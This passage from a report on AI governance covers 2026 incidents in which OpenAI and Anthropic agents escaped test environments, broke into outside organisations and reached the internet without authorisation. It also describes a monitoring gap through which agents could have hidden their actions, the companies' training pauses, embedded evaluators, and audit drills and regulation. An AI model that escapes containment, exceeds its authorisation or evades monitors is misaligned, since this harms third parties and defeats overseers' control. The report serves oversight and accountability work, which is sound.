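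The most important limit on METR's study is its narrow scope, which covered how the agents behaved from late June to 13 July but excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. The account of who received warnings and why the tests continued therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is detailed and often embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used OpenAI's own report to show that the company had failed to act. But nobody independent has established whether the staff on call in June felt free to stop a test that colleagues wanted to finish.

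METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of the misconduct, including whether particular training runs encouraged it and whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

### Pauses and a shelved release

After the incident, OpenAI interrupted its work several times. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. It lasted two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

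In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company did not announce this until 23 October.

Before resuming frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

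In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth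 incident, Reuters reported.

| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | Trigger | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal research model and its derivatives, 25 July | The Hugging Face break-in | Only case by case, under new restrictions |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, August | The break-in, and concern about what its next model could do | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
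| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | No date given in the September report |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins during its own tests | After several weeks for the training environments |

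These decisions required sacrifices from the companies. OpenAI says the August pause took substantial engineering work and delayed its research, and its decision to publish a long account of its mistakes suggests that it cares about more than speed. OpenAI also seems to be responding faster. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. The September pause appears to have begun on or about the day of the incident.

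But outsiders had suffered a break-in before either company made its large changes. OpenAI had spent two months tightening security when a model escaped again in September. Its review of past activity has led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour by its agents. One was the agency behind Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI did not notify for almost three months.

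A rise in reported incidents may partly reflect more careful searching, so it doesn't prove that the models became more dangerous. The shelved release is the strongest evidence in the companies' favour, because OpenAI seems to have acted on a test result before anyone outside the company was harmed, whereas in 2025 it had released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Still, the reasons for shelving the newer model come from a press report, and most of the other pauses are better evidence that companies respond well to problems than that they prevent them.

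Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

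### More of the work done by the models

The companies have more to supervise while they repair their supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If its staff still wrote as much code as before, the total would be nearly five times what it was. They probably write less, so the real increase should be smaller, but people or software must still check a large amount of code that no person wrote.

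The company's figures for research have risen even faster. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The figure may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model might credit other models with too much or too little of the work.

Research is also harder to check than code. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a supervisor reviewing an experiment may need to know which alternatives the model considered and which results it left out. If the model also chooses the next experiment, a mistake can affect weeks of work before anyone finds it. People who no longer run experiments themselves may become worse at spotting such mistakes, although nobody seems to have measured this at an AI company.

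Automated monitoring reduces the work of supervision, but people still have to answer the alerts. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, and its monitor raises a false alarm on one in every thousand. If each of those 100 false alarms takes 30 minutes to resolve, resolving them all takes 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people. If the number of tasks triples and the team stays the same size, it can spend only ten minutes on each alarm.

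Under a rule like OpenAI's, a team that runs out of time should pause more tasks. Its managers may prefer to raise the alert threshold instead, which would let the work continue but also let more misconduct through. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in three thousand would solve the problem if the monitor still caught the same misconduct. To check that it did, the developer would need to insert examples of misconduct, just as the agency inserts errors to test its caseworkers.

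### Anthropic's altered promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports and published plans for improving safety. Semafor reported that the new version also dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

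Under Anthropic's old pledge, inadequate safeguards alone were supposed to halt development. Under the new one, halting also depends on what rivals are doing. Anthropic may know little about rivals' unreleased models, and it has a commercial reason to think they are close behind. The condition about rivals is also least likely to be met when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks.

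One serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious developer stops alone, less cautious ones may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure also provides little protection, and it might be better to admit this in advance. But every developer can use the first argument to justify continuing. It supports joint commitments or regulation better than it supports each company deciding alone.

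The Risk Reports at least give outsiders a written argument to challenge. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. It published its original review, an updated one and an explanation of the differences. The updated review accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR therefore seems to have had enough standing to influence how the company described its risks, which is easier than getting it to delay a model.

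METR had also run a wider pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to each company's most capable internal models for the assessment. Outsiders had begun to examine internal use several months before the Hugging Face incident, but in short exercises that depended on each company's cooperation.

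### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which developers would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that the AI evaluator METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish their findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

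Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged advice and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are considerably better than those of the August investigation at OpenAI.

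Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

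Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is hard to reconcile with that standard, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. The letter's signatories may gain from a rule that excludes a large rival, but bank supervisors have long had the same concern about incentives.

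Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small team can still find serious problems if it chooses well what to examine, but the absence of reported problems in an area would be weak evidence that the area is safe.

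The comparison with banks has another weakness. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR's main power is to publish. Publishing can put effective pressure on a company that wants customers and governments to trust it. It would help less in an emergency, when METR might not publish its criticism of a decision until weeks later.

OpenAI took longer to start and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

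| OpenAI's assessor | Task in the first phase |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own monitors missed |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce | Part of the first phase, which focuses on models' alignment and on safeguards in training and internal use |

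Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, thinks the organisations are well chosen but the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because assessors get the access each task needs rather than the access an employee would have. An evaluator with limited access can answer the questions the company has agreed to, but may miss the ones it didn't think to ask. METR can set its own priorities within its chosen training run, which is better than following a list of tests from OpenAI.

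Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects the company from gossip but makes failures of authority harder to expose, because often only a conversation, not a transcript of what an agent did, can reveal that an employee wanted to stop a test and felt unable to.

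The arrangements can be compared using the conditions for effective challenge.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Strong, but very little time | No fee; OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information | Could publish, but not examine OpenAI's response |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Strong, but only six people | Can publish without approval; limited deletions | Broad access, with influence mainly through publication |
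| Accenture at Anthropic | A specialist AI business | Weak, because Anthropic pays it and is a business partner | Close access promised |
| OpenAI's assessors, from November | Strong | Mixed; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Access limited to agreed topics |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about developing models. A developer could give the findings that influence by agreeing to delay a training run or release after an evaluator objects in writing, until the board has answered the objection. The company would still make the final decision.

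Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

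OpenAI disputes their account, and it is unclear from the public evidence who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, an evaluator working inside the company with access to every file could still never hear from the person who first noticed a problem.

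## Testing whether an institution has the capacity it claims

A member of the invented agency's board knows far less about the agency than METR's staff know about Anthropic. She attends six meetings a year and reads papers that managers have written. An auditor who visits for two weeks or a regulator who sends a questionnaire knows little more. Each has to judge whether the agency could notice a fault, act on a criticism or cope without its AI system, usually without having seen the agency do any of these things.

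### Documents, interviews and demonstrations

Suppose the board member wants to know whether caseworkers are really allowed to overrule a flag without asking permission. She can read the procedure, ask the caseworkers, or have someone plant wrong flags and count how many the caseworkers reject.

Documents are easy to check, and a missing one can reveal a gap, since an agency without a written rule for stopping an AI system probably has no rule. But a policy shows only what somebody intended. Most Australian government bodies said in 2024 that they had an incident response plan, but auditors who examined two of them closely found both poorly prepared. Records that staff produce during routine work are better evidence because nobody wrote them for the auditor. For example, if a log shows that a caseworker has accepted every flag since March, although 68% of flags are wrong, her right to overrule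 them provides little protection against errors.

An interview might explain that record by revealing, for example, that her manager complained about how few claims she closed. Auditors can ask workers and their managers the same question separately, promise not to pass on names, and look into any disagreement. But people may honestly misjudge their own abilities or be too frightened to speak.

The best evidence that staff can do a task is a demonstration, in which they perform it while the auditor measures the result. A demonstration doesn't show why staff fail, though. If caseworkers miss half the planted errors, the auditor still has to find out whether they lacked time, training or confidence.

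### Maturity models and certificates

A maturity model describes levels of capability, often five, and an organisation works out which level it has reached in each area. The approach spread from a model for software suppliers that Carnegie Mellon University began developing for the US Department of Defense in the 1980s. At level 1, results typically depend on individual effort. At level 3, the organisation has standard routines, and at level 5 it measures and improves them.

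Such a model can draw attention to an area nobody had thought about. But it usually describes a whole organisation rather than one system, and an average can hide a gap. Suppose the agency rates itself 4 for policy, training and monitoring, 2 for independent challenge and 1 for its fallback. The average of 3 looks respectable, although nobody there knows how to work without the system. Legara and colleagues' readiness framework avoids this problem by not adding up the scores for its dimensions.

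Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI on dimensions such as accountability and resilience, using a scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases, and sets out the criteria and evidence so that others can dispute each rating. A manager who gives the agency a 4 for monitoring should also have to set out the criteria and evidence for that score, and acknowledge where others could reasonably disagree.

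ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, an organisation must satisfy an outside body that it has a policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, monitoring, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Certification is much better than self-assessment because an outsider examines records and talks to staff.

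But the certificate concerns the management system, not the performance of any particular AI system. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, and may leave out some of the standard's controls if it gives reasons. The agency could hold a certificate that excludes the claims department, or one that includes it even though caseworkers miss half the errors. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) notes that the standard requires documented monitoring processes, whereas NIST's 2026 report found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring. A certifier can confirm that the agency follows its procedure, but has no accepted way to judge whether the procedure would detect a fault. A board member should at least ask what the certificate covers, which controls the agency left out, and what problems the last audit found.

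The EU now has a related standard, EN 18286, for the quality management systems of AI providers. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the other harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still in development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A provider can therefore be presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements before the EU has a harmonised standard for human oversight.

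### Six demonstrations

A board could ask for the following demonstrations, with an auditor to run them. The pass marks are for the invented agency.

| Demonstration | Pass mark | What failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name every AI system and its owner within a day | The list includes ten tools that the auditor found independently in invoices and network logs, and each owner confirms the role | The inventory is out of date, or people own systems without knowing it |
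| Find planted errors | Caseworkers catch at least 31 of 50 | Reviewers lack time, training or the right information |
| Stop the system | The manager on duty stops the flags within an hour, without asking anyone | The power exists only in writing, or nobody knows how to use it |
| Run the fallback for a shift | Five staff check at least 90 claims chosen by the written rules, and payments go out on time | Skills have faded, or staff can't reach the files without the supplier's software |
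| Produce a challenge that changed a decision | A dated record from the past year shows the objection and the decision before and after it | Critics lack standing, or nobody is criticising |
| Reconstruct a past decision | Within two days, staff find the model version, prompt, output and caseworker's reasons for each claim the auditor picks | The agency can't answer an appeal properly or find everyone a fault affected |

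An auditor would learn little from planting a single error. Caseworkers who catch 70% of errors would fail such a test 30% of the time, and caseworkers who catch 50% would pass it half the time. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 31 caught, the better team has about a 92% chance of passing and the worse team about 6%. The auditor also needs to mix in claims without errors, as in the agency's own test.

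The same applies to past decisions, so the auditor should ask the agency to reconstruct ten randomly chosen decisions rather than one. If a fifth of the agency's records are incomplete, it has an 80% chance of reconstructing one decision but only about an 11% chance of reconstructing all ten.

A good agency can fail the challenge test by chance. If staff raise 20 challenges a year and one in ten deserves to succeed, the agency has a 12% chance of going a whole year without a successful challenge, but only about a 1.5% chance of going two years. An auditor should also ask what the institution gave up to make the change. A challenge that delayed a launch or reduced a department's savings is much better evidence of standing than one that corrected the wording of a letter.

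Other institutions would need different versions of this test. A hospital shouldn't switch off its bleed-detection tool on a busy night, but it could do so during the day with a second radiologist reading the scans. An AI developer could plant an example of misconduct in an agent's activity and time how long someone takes to pause the run.

### When a test becomes a performance

In 2015, US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An institution can also perform better during a test than it usually does, without meaning to deceive anyone. A head of claims who learns that an audit starts on Monday may naturally put the best caseworkers on the queue that week and postpone the training day.

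Whether warning staff about a test matters depends on the test. Drills in stopping the system are meant, like fire drills, to produce rehearsed behaviour, so that managers can stop it when they need to. The agency should announce its first drills because they also serve as training. It should hold later ones at awkward times, such as a Friday evening when two people are away and the department is behind on its targets. Planted errors are meant to measure how carefully staff check in an ordinary week, and a warning changes what they measure.

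Running both announced and unannounced tests can help the agency work out why caseworkers miss errors. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 planted errors in a week they know is a test, and 32 of 50 equally difficult ones when they don't know. The gap is too large to attribute to chance. The caseworkers evidently know how to recognise most errors, so more training would probably do little good. It would be better to ask why they check less carefully in a normal week. The most likely reason is that they have too many claims.

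The auditor should choose the date, the shift and the sample, not the department. Someone outside the claims department should write new errors each year, since staff will remember the old ones. The head of claims shouldn't earn a bonus for good test results, because that would be a reason to leak the date. Real events are useful too, because nobody staged them. If the system went down for three hours in May, the auditor can find out who noticed, what they did, and how many people's payments were late.

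Surprise tests also do harm, because the reduced service misses about six more serious errors a day than the system does. One unannounced stop a year seems worth that, but a weekly stop would not be.

### What the whole job takes

Besides checking flags and the random sample, the claims-checking system takes almost two posts of other work, at the usual 1,200 hours per post.

| Work at the invented agency | Hours a year | Posts |
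|---|---|---|
| Checking 10,000 flagged claims | 3,333 | 2.8 |
| Checking the random sample | 433 | 0.4 |
| Other upkeep, including updates and the test of reviewers | 767 | 0.6 |
| Owner and analyst | 720 | 0.6 |
| Independent challenge | 200 | 0.2 |
| Drills | 500 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5,953 | 5.0 |

The last three rows before the total are assumptions. The head of claims spends four hours a week on the system for 50 weeks, and the analyst spends two hours a day on it for 260 working days. The independent challenger does one full 80-hour review and investigates ten challenges at 12 hours each. Five people practise the fallback one day a month, which takes 420 hours a year, and the other demonstrations take 80 hours. The total leaves out incidents and the agency's 40 other AI tools.

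Checking flags accounts for 56% of the hours and is the only part of this work that a policy of "human review" obviously requires. An agency that budgets only for three caseworkers and a licence has not funded the other 44%.

### What to build first

Suppose the agency can afford only three posts, or 3,600 hours. It could spend nearly all of those hours checking flags. Or it could check fewer flags and keep most of the other work, cutting the analyst's time from two hours a day to one and drills from 500 hours to 100. The other work would then take 1,960 hours, leaving 1,640 for flags.

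| Three posts at the invented agency | Check every flag | Check the riskiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Flags checked | 10,000 | About 4,900 |
| Hours left for everything else | 267 | 1,960 |
| Serious errors found | 2,240 | About 1,700 |
| Chance of detecting the 1,000 new errors within a year | Low, with no random sample | About 78% |

These figures again assume that caseworkers catch 70% of errors and that the riskiest half of the flags contains 75% of them. The second plan catches about 540 fewer errors a year but gives the agency a good chance of noticing when something changes. If the new errors would otherwise continue for five years, and the agency detects and fixes the problem after one, it avoids 4,000 of them, enough to offset about seven years of the additional missed errors. The second plan is therefore better if a fault like this is likely to occur at least once in seven years,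 or a little more often given the 22% chance of missing it. DUO's risk scoring ran unevaluated for about eleven years, so a fault lasting five years doesn't seem far-fetched. But an agency with stable rules and claimants could reasonably prefer to check more flags.

Some safeguards depend on others, which helps to settle the order. The power to stop a system is of little use without a fallback, and a challenger needs evidence from the random sample. A sensible order would be this:

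1. List the systems, name an owner for each and give the manager on duty the power to stop them. Pay flagged claims as normal until someone has checked them. These steps take decisions more than staff, and the last one protects 6,800 people a year.
2. Write the fallback rules and spend a day testing them.
3. Have a person check every output that could take away someone's income before the agency acts on it.
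4. Start the random sample and the planted errors, to find out whether the checks work.
5. Arrange independent challenge.
6. Add reviewers, and consider a certificate if funders or the public ask for one.

An agency that can't afford the first four steps should use the system on fewer claims until it can.

Small agencies can share a team that provides independent challenge. An agency that needs 200 hours of challenge a year has only enough work for a sixth of a specialist's post, but twenty such agencies need 4,000 hours, enough for a team of three or four. The team would also be more independent, because no head of claims would write its members' appraisals. Each agency should keep its own system owner and its own power to stop the system, since both require someone who knows the local work and can act within the hour.

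### Who can demand proof

A board can ask for demonstrations at any time, but outsiders need an invitation or a legal power. Most of the laws that would give them that power have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | What it asks for | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems give oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
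| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems collect and analyse data on how they perform in use | Arguably 2 August 2026 |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies test and monitor high-impact AI, train its users and offer appeals | April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of large developers of frontier models | 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it use internal controls and outside auditors | September 2026, voluntary |

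The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new EU dates, postponed three sections of the AI Act's third chapter. These include Article 26 but not Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, dates the monitoring duty from 2 August 2026 for providers of AI in certain regulated products. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how an authority could enforce the duty before those rules apply. Suppliers would be wise to start collecting the data now.

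The delay is longer for systems already in use. If the invented agency were in the EU, its system would count as high-risk, because Annex III covers eligibility for public benefits. But under the amended Article 111, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such existing systems comply, unless a significant design change brings them under the Act sooner. A private firm may have no deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system that nobody has the power to check under these rules, although the bank would still have to satisfy its financial supervisor.

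The same amendments softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A firm could comply by running a course, even if no one learned to recognise a wrong output.

The European Commission has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers will have to carry out under Article 27 of the EU AI Act from December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that these deployers will have to send the results to the authorities and update the assessment when relevant circumstances change. The Commission is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. It could use the template to ask for the results of a stop drill or a planted-error test, which would make the assessment much harder to complete through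 paperwork alone.

In the United States, M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices. But an agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can waive a practice. The agency has to report waivers to the White House budget office, which provides some check. The White House accord is even weaker because nobody can enforce it in court.

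### Whether regulators can check

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and some systems built on them. National authorities supervise most other systems and deployers. In Germany, these are the Federal Network Agency and, for AI used in regulated financial services, the financial supervisor BaFin, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

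Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* put the AI Office's total staff at about 145 in August 2026, citing a Commission official, with around 35 working on the most powerful models. It reported that this work would probably take more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales slowed hiring. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put it at 37. By late September the New York Times was reporting about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, and at that rate 36 officials working on nothing else could cover six companies.

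tportal reports that the unit also lacked a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The official who then took over has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. This might not matter much if the staff have that experience, since a head of unit also needs to know how to get things done in Brussels.

The office has strong formal powers. It can request access to models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview companies' staff and has opened a confidential channel for employees to report illegal conduct. Both could help the office hear from employees who are afraid to speak openly.

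So far the office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

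Written questions are a reasonable start for a small team, but companies write the answers, so the regulator needs some way to check them. In an open letter in November, which Uuk summarises, signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but it is hard to see how 40 people could verify much of what the largest developers tell them.

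The office could test how much it can verify by choosing one claim, such as a company's statement that its monitor catches 95% of planted misconduct, and trying to reproduce the result within a month. If it failed, it would learn whether it lacked people, access or expertise.

Its authority also has gaps. The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is longer than the time between the first warnings at OpenAI in May and the company's report on the attack in August.

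Less information is available about the national authorities, which will have to check most hospitals, banks and public agencies. There seems to be no published EU-wide count of their AI specialists. The 2026 regulation gives delays in setting up national arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which suggests that many authorities were not ready.

Rost argues that oversight depends on whether the overseer can evaluate the system, and that extra access helps less as systems become more capable. Simple sentencing tools in US courts are opaque mainly because their makers keep them secret, so a reviewer with statistical training could assess one if the law required disclosure. With frontier models that can recognise a test, even full access might not show how they would behave when they aren't being tested. The US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall devices and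 keeps a database of reported harm, received the highest accountability rating of those Rost explains in detail. It had authorised over 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI. Rost acknowledges that six cases aren't enough to separate the effect of a system's capabilities from the effect of a well-designed regulator.

This is fairly encouraging for most deployers. The invented agency's regulator can plant 50 errors, or ask the manager on duty to stop the model, if it has a few people who know the benefits system, the right to visit, and perhaps a week. It doesn't need to understand how the model works.

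### Whether governance improves results

No study seems to have compared organisations that do these things with similar ones that don't, and measured which had fewer harmful errors from AI. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that this is impossible to know unless somebody monitors incidents and effects. The best evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. The paper reports that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow. Both findings suggest that a reporting rule does little by itself.

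Research on surgical checklists shows that high reported compliance does not guarantee better outcomes. Before an operation, the team pauses to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist. Ontario then pressed its hospitals to adopt checklists, and they reported very high compliance. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 of these hospitals and found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

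Both studies compared results before and after, without random assignment, and Ontario's lower starting rate left less room for improvement. But one plausible explanation for the different results is that the first hospitals had chosen to change how their teams worked, while some in Ontario had only added a form. If so, a law requiring AI drills could lead institutions to complete many drills without improving their decisions much.

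Du Pont's figures on its maintenance programme also didn't come from random assignment. Benefits agencies could run a randomised test at little cost. If twenty of them plan to introduce planted errors and stop drills, they could draw lots to choose which ten start this year, with the rest starting next year. Before the second ten start, an outside team could check a random sample of decisions at all twenty and count the serious errors that remained.
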